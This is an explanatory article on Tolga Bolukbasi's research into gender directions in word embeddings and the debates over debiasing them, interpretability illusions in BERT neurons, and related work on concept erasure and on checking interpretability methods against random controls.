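# Tolga Bolukbasi on embedding bias, interpretability illusions and training-data attribution

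## Who Tolga Bolukbasi is and the ideas his work uses

Tolga Bolukbasi is a machine-learning researcher at Google who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. He took his doctorate at Boston University under Venkatesh Saligrama. According to his homepage, his doctoral work focused mainly on machine learning with natural trade-offs, such as those between cost and quality when running a computer-vision model, or between bias and representation in language models. The homepage lists him as a Boston-based senior researcher and software engineer on Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR). Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) list him under Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, though they published their code through PAIR.

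His other work, listed on Google Research's *Tolga Bolukbasi* page, includes two methods for mapping which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. XRAI (2019) scores whole regions, and Guided Integrated Gradients (2021) aims to remove noise from such maps. He also worked on the Language Interpretability Tool (2020), an open-source browser program for examining why a language model made a given prediction.

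Three lines of Bolukbasi's research concern language. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, asked whether the numerical representations of words used in software carry gender stereotypes, and whether the stereotypes can be removed without losing useful associations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, asked whether a single unit of a language model has a meaning that a person can infer from the sentences that activate it most. In the fact-tracing papers, from 2022 on, he and his colleagues ask which texts in a model's training data led it to make a particular factual statement.

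His public record is mainly technical papers with several authors, as listed on dblp's bibliography page *Tolga Bolukbasi*. He is the first of five authors on the 2016 paper and one of three equal first authors on the 2021 paper. On the 2024 paper he is third of five, behind Tyler Chang, who did the work as a student researcher at Google. The claims in each paper therefore belong to the whole team.

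All three lines draw on the same small stock of mathematics. Most of it needs only multiplication and addition.

### Words as lists of numbers

A vector is a list of numbers. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Three hundred numbers specify a point in a space nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector. A computer calculates the vectors from text, based on which words occur near each other.

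The idea behind this goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word "ongchoi" in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Suppose someone who doesn't know the word reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice. If they have seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

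The simplest way to put this into numbers is to count how often words appear near each other. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, so "cherry" gets the vector (442, 8, 2). "Digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). A reader can tell from the vectors alone that "digital" and "information" are related.

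A full table of counts would need a column for every word in the vocabulary, typically 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and nearly every entry would be zero. Word2vec, the software behind the embedding that the 2016 paper mainly studies, learns much shorter vectors instead, with 300 numbers per word in that embedding. Individually, these numbers have no clear interpretation, unlike the counts in a "pie" column. Word2vec also gives each word exactly one vector regardless of the sentence, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer accessory have the same vector.

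### Dot product, cosine and projection

To compare two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. This sum is the dot product. Take v = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8):

v · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The dot product of two vectors is large when both have large values in the same places, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions.

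The dot product is a flawed measure of similarity because long vectors get high scores with almost everything. In a table of counts, common words have long vectors because they occur near many other words. The usual remedy is to divide the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which is about 2.24 for v and exactly 1 for u, so their cosine is 2 / (2.24 × 1), or about 0.89. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. On the Wikipedia counts, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

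For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine. Both the 2016 and 2024 papers rescale their vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the two terms are nearly interchangeable there.

Projection measures how much of v lies along u. Because u has length 1, this amount is just the dot product, 2. Multiplying u by 2 gives the projection, (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Any vector can be split this way into a part along a chosen direction and a part with no component in that direction. Discarding the first part and keeping the second is the basic operation with which the 2016 paper tries to remove gender from words.

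One way to get a direction such as u is to subtract one word's vector from another's. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" gives the step from "woman" to "man". Bolukbasi and colleagues note that in embeddings this step is known to be roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". If many such pairs give roughly parallel steps, the line they share is a candidate for a gender direction, a line through the space along which gender varies. It is only a candidate because any list of 300 numbers that are not all zero defines a direction, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a given direction stands for something people have a word for, or that a given concept has a direction of its own.

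### How a model learns

Word2vec starts with random vectors and improves them by learning to tell true pairs of neighbouring words from false ones. From a phrase such as "a tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair, and it makes false pairs by drawing random words, such as "apricot" and "Tolstoy". To estimate the probability that a pair is true, the program takes the dot product of the two vectors and applies the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives 0.5 for a dot product of zero and approaches 1 as the dot product grows. The task serves only to train the vectors, which become the embedding.

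The loss measures how good the model's guess is. For a true pair, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the pair being real. Suppose that "apricot" currently has the vector (2, 1) as a central word and "jam" has (1, −2) as a neighbour. (Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for each role.) Their dot product is 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A perfect guess would have a loss of 0.

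The gradient lists, for each adjustable number in the model, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up a little. For the two coordinates of "jam" the gradient is (−1, −0.5), so the loss falls if both go up slightly. To lower the loss, training takes a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, "jam" moves from (1, −2) to (1.1, −1.95), its dot product with "apricot" becomes 0.25, the probability rises to 0.56 and the loss drops to 0.58. For a false pair, the same rule pushes the two vectors apart. When this is repeated over a large body of text, words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors near one another.

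A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words given the words around them. It learns by the same procedure on a far larger scale, adjusting millions or billions of numbers called parameters. The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here the probability the model gave to the word that actually appeared in the text. One test prompt that Chang and colleagues use is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with "USA" as the correct continuation. If a model gives "USA" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6.

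The largest model in their paper has 8 billion parameters, so the gradient for a single piece of text has up to 8 billion entries. Because the gradient is still a vector, one can compare the gradients of two texts by dot product or cosine, as with two word vectors. The fact-tracing papers build on the fact that if the two gradients point the same way, a small training step on one text also lowers the loss on the other.

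Models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of ordinary text, which needs no labels because the right answers are already in the text. In fine-tuning, training continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller collection aimed at a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. The difference matters when tracing where a model got a fact. Chang and colleagues point to considerable evidence that much of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which also has by far the most text to search.

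### BERT, its sentence vector and its neurons

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) designed it to analyse text, and unlike a chatbot's model, it is not normally used to write text. It is a transformer, a kind of network made of stacked layers in which the vector for each word takes in information from the vectors of other words. In BERT, this information comes from the words on both sides, whereas most models that generate text use only the words that come before.

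A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a starting vector from a table, much as in a word embedding, with an added component for its position in the text. Each layer then revises every token's vector. The 2021 study uses the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues mainly report on, which has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. By the last layer, "mouse" has a different vector in a sentence about cheese than in a sentence about keyboards, whereas a word2vec table has the same vector for the word in both.

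BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. The main task is filling in blanks. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT has to predict the original token in all three cases. The blank marker never appears when people use the model, so the mixture is meant to keep BERT from learning to focus only on positions that have one. In the other task, BERT is given two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, which it did half the time.

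The sentence vector comes from this other task. Every input to BERT begins with a special marker that stands for no word. Like any token, the marker has a vector that each layer revises with information from the rest of the input. BERT uses the marker's final vector for its prediction about the two passages, and that vector's 768 numbers then serve as a summary of the whole input. For a task such as sorting reviews, one adds a small classifier that takes this vector as input, then fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

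It is less clear how well the vector summarizes the input before any fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", because it was trained on the passage-matching task. Bolukbasi and colleagues take it from a BERT that had not been fine-tuned. Their reasons include that a popular software library does so by default and that the BERT paper uses the same vector, although the BERT paper uses it after fine-tuning. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, are more positive about the vector. They say it will tend to contain information about the whole input, since the passage-matching classifier works directly from it. Both remarks can be true, because a vector may hold a good deal of information about a sentence and still be a poor guide to which sentences have similar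 meanings.

In the 2021 study, a neuron is one coordinate of this sentence vector, so the final layer has 768 of them. A neuron's activation on a sentence is the value of its coordinate. If the sentence vector were (2, 1), the first neuron would have an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 1. Other researchers often use "neuron" to mean units like the 3,072 inside each layer of BERT, which work on the vectors as they pass through.

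To find out what a neuron might encode, researchers sort a collection of sentences by the neuron's value and read the ones at the top, called the top-activating sentences. The neuron's value is also a dot product, since (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2. A neuron is therefore a direction in the sense given above, one that runs along an axis of the space. The same sorting works for a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8), or for one chosen at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the dot product of a sentence vector with any of these directions the projection score.

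## The gender direction in word embeddings and the attempt to remove it

The 2016 paper centres on a word2vec embedding that was free to download. The embedding covers 3 million words and phrases from Google News articles, of which Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 common lower-case ones. When they projected the names of occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege were furthest towards "he". They remark that one might have hoped for little gender bias, because professional journalists wrote many of the articles.

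They illustrate the possible harm with an imagined search engine. Two computer science students at the same university have web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. When someone searches for a computer science PhD student there, an engine that uses the embedding to judge relevance will rank John's page higher, because computing terms lie closer to male names.

### Finding the direction

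The difference between the vectors for a single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender, since "man" is also an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). The team therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. The ten differences aren't parallel, so the team used principal component analysis, which finds the line that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a set of vectors. One line accounted for most of the variation, which would have been spread far more evenly over several lines if the ten vectors had been random. The team took that line as the gender direction and called the vector of length 1 along it g.

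A gender direction captures both stereotypes and definitions. The team asked American crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that carry a stereotype, such as "sewing", and kept the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind. Checking whether a word's vector was closer to "she" or to "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Deleting g from every word would therefore remove the slant of "receptionist" but also damage the distinction between "queen" and "king", so the method needs a list of words to leave unchanged. Using dictionary definitions, the team chose 218 gender-specific words by hand, then trained a classifier to find more, which brought the total to 6,449 of the 3 million words. They treated the rest as gender-neutral. They admit that the choice is partly subjective and that some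 words, such as "rabbi", are borderline.

### Measuring direct and indirect bias

Direct bias is the tendency of gender-neutral words to lean towards one gender. For a set N of such words, the team defines it as an average:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The sum runs over the words w in N, and the exponent c sets how strictly to count small components along g. With c = 1, the result is the average absolute cosine between a word and g. For 327 occupations it was 0.08, which the team reads as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial component along g. That average is modest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.05 on average. The occupations at the two ends of g are stronger evidence of stereotyping.

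Indirect bias concerns two neutral words that are similar partly because both lean the same way. To measure it, the team removes g from both words, rescales what is left to length 1 (written w′ and v′ here), and calculates what fraction of the original similarity has gone:

β(w, v) = (w · v − w′ · v′) / (w · v)

Suppose, with invented vectors, that g is the first of three coordinates, "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Both vectors have length 1, and their similarity is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. Removing g sets both first coordinates to zero and shortens each vector to 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 restores the lengths and gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose similarity is 0.6. The gender share is the drop in similarity divided by the original similarity, 0.144 / 0.744, or about 19%. In the real embedding, the team's figure is 67% for this pair and −1% for "pitcher"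 and "softball", as expected for two words related through the game.

### Neutralizing and equalizing

Hard debiasing has two steps. The first, neutralizing, subtracts from every gender-neutral word's vector its projection on g and rescales the result to length 1, as in the "receptionist" example.

A word like "babysit" lies much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and neutralizing alone doesn't fix this, because those two words also differ outside g. Equalizing replaces the parts of "grandmother" and "grandfather" outside g with their average, then places the two words at equal distances on either side of zero along g. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "babysit" is (0, 0, 1) after neutralizing, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "grandfather" is (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarities to "babysit" are 0.8 and 0.6. The average of the pair outside g is (0, 0, 0.7), so the words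 become (0.71, 0, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0, 0.7), and each now has a similarity of 0.7 to "babysit". They still differ along g, which preserves the analogy between she–he and grandmother–grandfather. Equalizing also removes any other difference between them, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb for exempting someone from a new rule.

A soft variant transforms the whole space to shrink the neutral words' projections on g while changing the similarities between words as little as possible. However, it removed fewer stereotypes.

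### What the tests showed

The team checked the measure against human opinion by having ten crowd workers judge whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections on the she–he line (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

In the main test, a program listed the 150 word pairs that best matched she–he, and ten workers judged each pair. At least half the workers called 29 pairs (19%) stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the share fell to 6%. The number of pairs that workers found appropriate, such as queen–king, stayed about the same. Scores on two standard tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

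The benchmark scores are good evidence that the method does little general damage. The fall in stereotyped pairs is weaker evidence that it removes bias, because the program looks for pairs whose difference is parallel to the difference between "she" and "he", and the method has deleted nearly the same direction from the neutral words. The team had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered only an example. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest the softball end of a softball–football line. "Bookkeeper" stayed in the five but fell from second place to fourth.

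The team also responds to the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They answer that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that reducing bias in embeddings can help, in a small way, to reduce it in society. At the least, they say, machine learning shouldn't amplify it. They grant that a gender association may be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommend that people "err on the side of neutrality". Their argument depends on the risk of amplification, which they illustrate with the imagined search engine but don't measure in a working system.

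### The dispute over analogies

The paper's title comes from the analogy puzzle "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" The usual program takes the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and returns the word closest to the result. Often the closest word is the one it started from, so the program excludes the words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, object that this rules out the unbiased answer. When they removed the exclusion, the program returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker", and for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" it returned "doctor".

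Kai-Wei Chang, the second author of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, replied on Twitter in May 2019 that an appendix discusses this problem, and that it was "exactly the reason" they had designed a different algorithm. Their algorithm takes only the pair she–he as input, so nobody has to choose a word such as "doctor" beforehand. It scores every pair of words by the cosine between the difference of their vectors and the difference of the vectors for "she" and "he", and ignores pairs more than a set distance apart.

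The reply holds for the 19% and 6% figures, which come from the team's own algorithm. It doesn't hold for the homemaker analogy in the title, which Nissim and colleagues note came from the usual program. "Computer programmer" isn't among the 50,000 most frequent entries to which the team limited its analysis. The team's algorithm can't return the starting word either, because a word minus itself has no direction. Its answers also depend on the settings. For man–doctor and woman, it gives "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "gynecologist" with 100,000, and "nurse" again with the original vocabulary and a slightly tighter distance limit. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they doubt that analogies are a good way to measure them.

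### What remains after the direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) make a more damaging criticism in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They agree that the method perfectly removes g from neutral words, but argue that g is only an indicator of bias and that most of the bias remains without it.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 neutral words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". They used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

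In the invented vectors above, removing g lowered the similarity of "receptionist" and "softball" from 0.744 to 0.6, which is still high. If many words with the same stereotype stay this similar to one another, they remain clustered even though none of them has a component along g. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The indirect-bias formula does not detect this clustering because it treats everything outside g, including all of the remaining 0.6, as unrelated to gender.

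Some of the clumping reflects topic rather than stereotype. The words in the experiment included "breastfeeding" and "training camp", and any sensible embedding would group words about infants together and words about sport together. The 2016 team's stated aims included preserving the associations among fashion words or among football words while reducing gender associations between neutral words. It is hard to do both when the same similarity reflects both topic and stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry applies in either case, since a program that screens CVs could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs without ever using "he" or "she".

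### A test in a working classifier

In the same year, Bolukbasi and two Google colleagues, Prost and Thain, tried the method on a practical task in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). They used 397,340 short online biographies to train a network to predict which of 28 occupations a person had. They measured bias by the true positive rate gap, which for surgeons is the difference between the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons whom the network labels as surgeons. They averaged this gap over all the occupations. They also trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

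| Word vectors used | Occupation accuracy | True positive rate gap | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Original, with gendered words cut from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing made the classifier more biased. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the words that state a person's gender, such as "she" and "his", which the method leaves unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, erratic projections on g normally obscure those of the few gendered words. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' projections to zero, which removes this noise and makes the gender signal clearer.

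Their stronger variant treats every word as neutral, so "he" and "she" end up with the same vector, as do the members of every other equalized pair. This cut the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Both steps were necessary. Removing g from all words without equalizing raised the gap to 0.103, and equalizing alone lowered it only to 0.080. The variant gives up the 2016 aim of keeping definitional gender. That loss matters little for sorting biographies but would be serious in a task such as translation.

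### Concept erasure and current language models

Researchers now call the general problem concept erasure, which means altering vectors so that a classifier can't recover a chosen property from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved it for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the coordinates. They proved that such a classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It uses labelled examples, so nobody has to choose word pairs.

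They tested LEACE on BERT's sentence vectors for biographies from the same collection. Erasing gender reduced an occupation classifier's gap from 0.198 to 0.084 (they average the gaps differently, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table) and its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg trained. It also applies only to the data used to fit the method, so *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) tests erasure on separate data. And two groups can have equal averages overall but still differ within a subset, such as nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in image embeddings of chest X-rays. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect whether a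 patient had a chest tube, provided it compared patients with the same diagnosis.

Other researchers remove directions inside a language model while it runs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants. They used real CVs and changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender. The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When the prompt also described a real company and its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

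To counter this, they averaged each model's internal vectors over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference as the direction u. At every layer and every token, they then moved the projection on u to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

When b = 0, this is the same subtraction used in neutralizing. They chose the midpoint because setting the projection to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. In the four open models they treated, bias fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. Scores on a broad knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

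This is better evidence than the 2016 analogy count because the outcome is a decision, not another measurement along the deleted direction. The directions came from artificial texts but worked on real CVs, which partly addresses the warning in Bolukbasi's 2021 paper about directions checked on only one dataset. They worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to keep race and gender from affecting the decision. They don't claim to have removed stereotypes from the models, which may still associate "nurse" with women.

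Deleting any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so later studies add controls. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used the difference between a model's internal vectors for Black and White names to turn approvals into denials. Differences between names from the same racial group were far less effective. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared removing demographic directions with an instruction to ignore demographics. Removal did at least as well in 16 of 18 cases, but a comparison with random directions suggested that at high strengths part of the effect came from disturbing the model in general.

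Removing one direction may also not be enough. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) removed four directions from selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. In BERT, the average difference in the model's confidence between "he" and "she" versions of a sentence fell from 46 to 19 points. Results on a second, broader test of stereotypes were inconsistent, and the models in this pilot study were small and old.

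The biases have changed since 2016. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models make hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Models further trained to follow instructions and social norms chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Karvonen and Marks did not look for a direction for this disability bias.

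## Why a BERT neuron seemed to mean different things

When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" Judging by these questions, the neuron seems to detect song titles, or perhaps this form of question. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The team calls this an interpretability illusion, a pattern that seems to show what a neuron encodes but changes when the dataset changes.

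With BERT, the team started from a direction and tried to infer which concept it represented, an approach that had worked well in image models. This reversed the method of the 2016 work, which was to look for the direction of a known concept, gender.

### People found patterns in random directions too

The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, or corpora. Two came from Wikipedia, and the others were the Quora questions and a sample of online novels. For a randomly chosen neuron, two annotators read the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated it and looked for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They also read sets of ten sentences that most activated a random direction, and sets of ten chosen at random. The annotators knew which corpus they were reading, but not whether the sentences were chosen for high activation or at random.

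| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as neurons did, even though nothing in the model's training gives a random direction a meaning of its own. The patterns were also as strong, covering about seven of the ten sentences in both cases. A clear pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the model, because the same procedure finds a pattern for almost any direction. The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators weren't simply finding patterns everywhere. Sentences at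 the far end of a direction do resemble one another, and the team set out to explain why.

### Where the patterns come from

This happened partly because the corpora occupy different regions of the space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector alone with high accuracy. Picking the top sentences in each corpus is therefore like picking the northernmost villages of Spain and of Chile. The villages within each country resemble each other, but the two groups have little in common, and nobody could learn what "north" means from either group.

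The comparison is imperfect because neurons often reach higher values in one corpus than in another. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the value ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus scored above all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would have shown only one of the two patterns.

The villages in each group are alike because they are close together, and the team's second cause is similar. BERT gives similar sentences nearby vectors, so the top ten may be a clump of neighbours that happens to lie at the edge of the space. To test this, the team took each top sentence's ten nearest neighbours in the full space and made a histogram of the dot products between the sentence and its neighbours. They made another from the dot products among the top sentences themselves, then measured the overlap:

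L = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two histograms in each bin. Identical histograms give 1 and histograms with no overlap give 0. This locality score averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference was statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 5% level in either of the two Wikipedia corpora taken separately (p = 0.090 and 0.064).

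The team concludes that the patterns come mainly from this local clumping. The scores are stronger evidence that clumping contributes than that it is the main cause. They are averages per sentence, so their absolute size is hard to interpret, and a concept with its own true direction could also bring similar sentences together. The team acknowledges the second problem but points out that such a concept can't explain a pattern that changes from one corpus to the next.

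A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, appeared 56 times. This may be why song titles turned up for neuron 221. These outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the team left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

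Finally, some patterns were probably in the annotators' heads. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

### Concepts with and without a direction

The team distinguishes three ways BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept has no such direction, although sentences about mathematics are still close together.

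To look for directions, the team took 915 words and symbols that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by the neuron's value, cut it into five equal groups and counted each word in each group. They then looked for steady trends, in which the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five different counts can come in 120 orders, and two of those are steady, so chance alone would produce a trend in 1.7% of cases. The actual rate in a single corpus was between 23% and 30%.

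Only 1.9% of neuron and word pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora. The 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus, so it isn't the right comparison. If trends occurred in each corpus at the observed rate but independently of the other corpora, only about 0.5% of pairs would have one in all four. Some global directions therefore seem to exist, though most trends belong to particular corpora. The words involved are mostly grammatical. The quotation mark had trends along the most neurons, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was", which suggests that these directions track style and sentence structure more than subject matter.

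The team's main advice is to test any interpretation on several datasets, including any direction used to remove bias from a sentence model.

The study covers only one model and mainly its last layer, with an informal look at layers 2 and 7. The annotation results for neurons come from only 25 sets of sentences, five of them from Quora. Because the team didn't fine-tune BERT, its sentence vector may be a particularly poor place to look for clearly defined concepts.

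### Illusions in interventions

Researchers can avoid relying on example sentences by changing a model's internal values and seeing how its output changes. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a different illusion that can arise in such experiments.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the values of one component, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall locations. A narrower version replaces only the projection of those values onto one direction. If this also changes the answer, it seems to show that the model stores the information along that direction.

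A tiny network shows how this can mislead. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so it equals x, and only the third unit contributes to it. For x = 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1). Replacing the projection on v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the projection from a run with x = 5 adds 2 to each of the first two units. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input were 5, although the network doesn't normally use v. The intervention uses the information about x in the first unit, which can't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which can affect the output but is normally inactive.

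To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues discard the part of a direction that can't affect the output and check whether the intervention still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects genuine directions. They apply it to (0, 0, 1), the third unit itself. Even this direction has a part with no effect, because lowering the second unit by 0.4 while raising the third by 0.8 leaves the output unchanged. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5, but the same is true for v, so in this network the check can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

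Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In one experiment, the language model GPT-2 had to predict whether John or Mary receives a bottle of milk. Interventions on hidden units changed its answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a finer measure, the shift in the model's preference between the two names.

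The dispute doesn't affect the BERT result, because Bolukbasi's team never intervened in the model. But both sides expect directions like v to be common, so a successful intervention shows only that a direction can control the output. Further evidence is needed to show that the model normally uses that direction.

### A control with untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders offer a closer parallel to the random directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and usually interpret them much as the BERT team interpreted neurons, by looking at the texts that activate them most. Often a language model reads these texts and describes the feature, and the usual score measures how well the description predicts when the feature will be active.

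Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to transformers with random parameters and found overall scores similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that text is highly structured. Even a random network starts from a distinct vector for each word, so a feature can pick out a particular word without the network having learned anything about it.

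The BERT study used random directions in a trained model, while Heap and colleagues randomized the whole model. Both found easily described patterns where there was no learned concept. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing results with those from a random model. Their finding shows that a high average score can't establish that a trained model's features reflect learning, but it doesn't show that those features are meaningless.

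### The 2026 findings on single neurons

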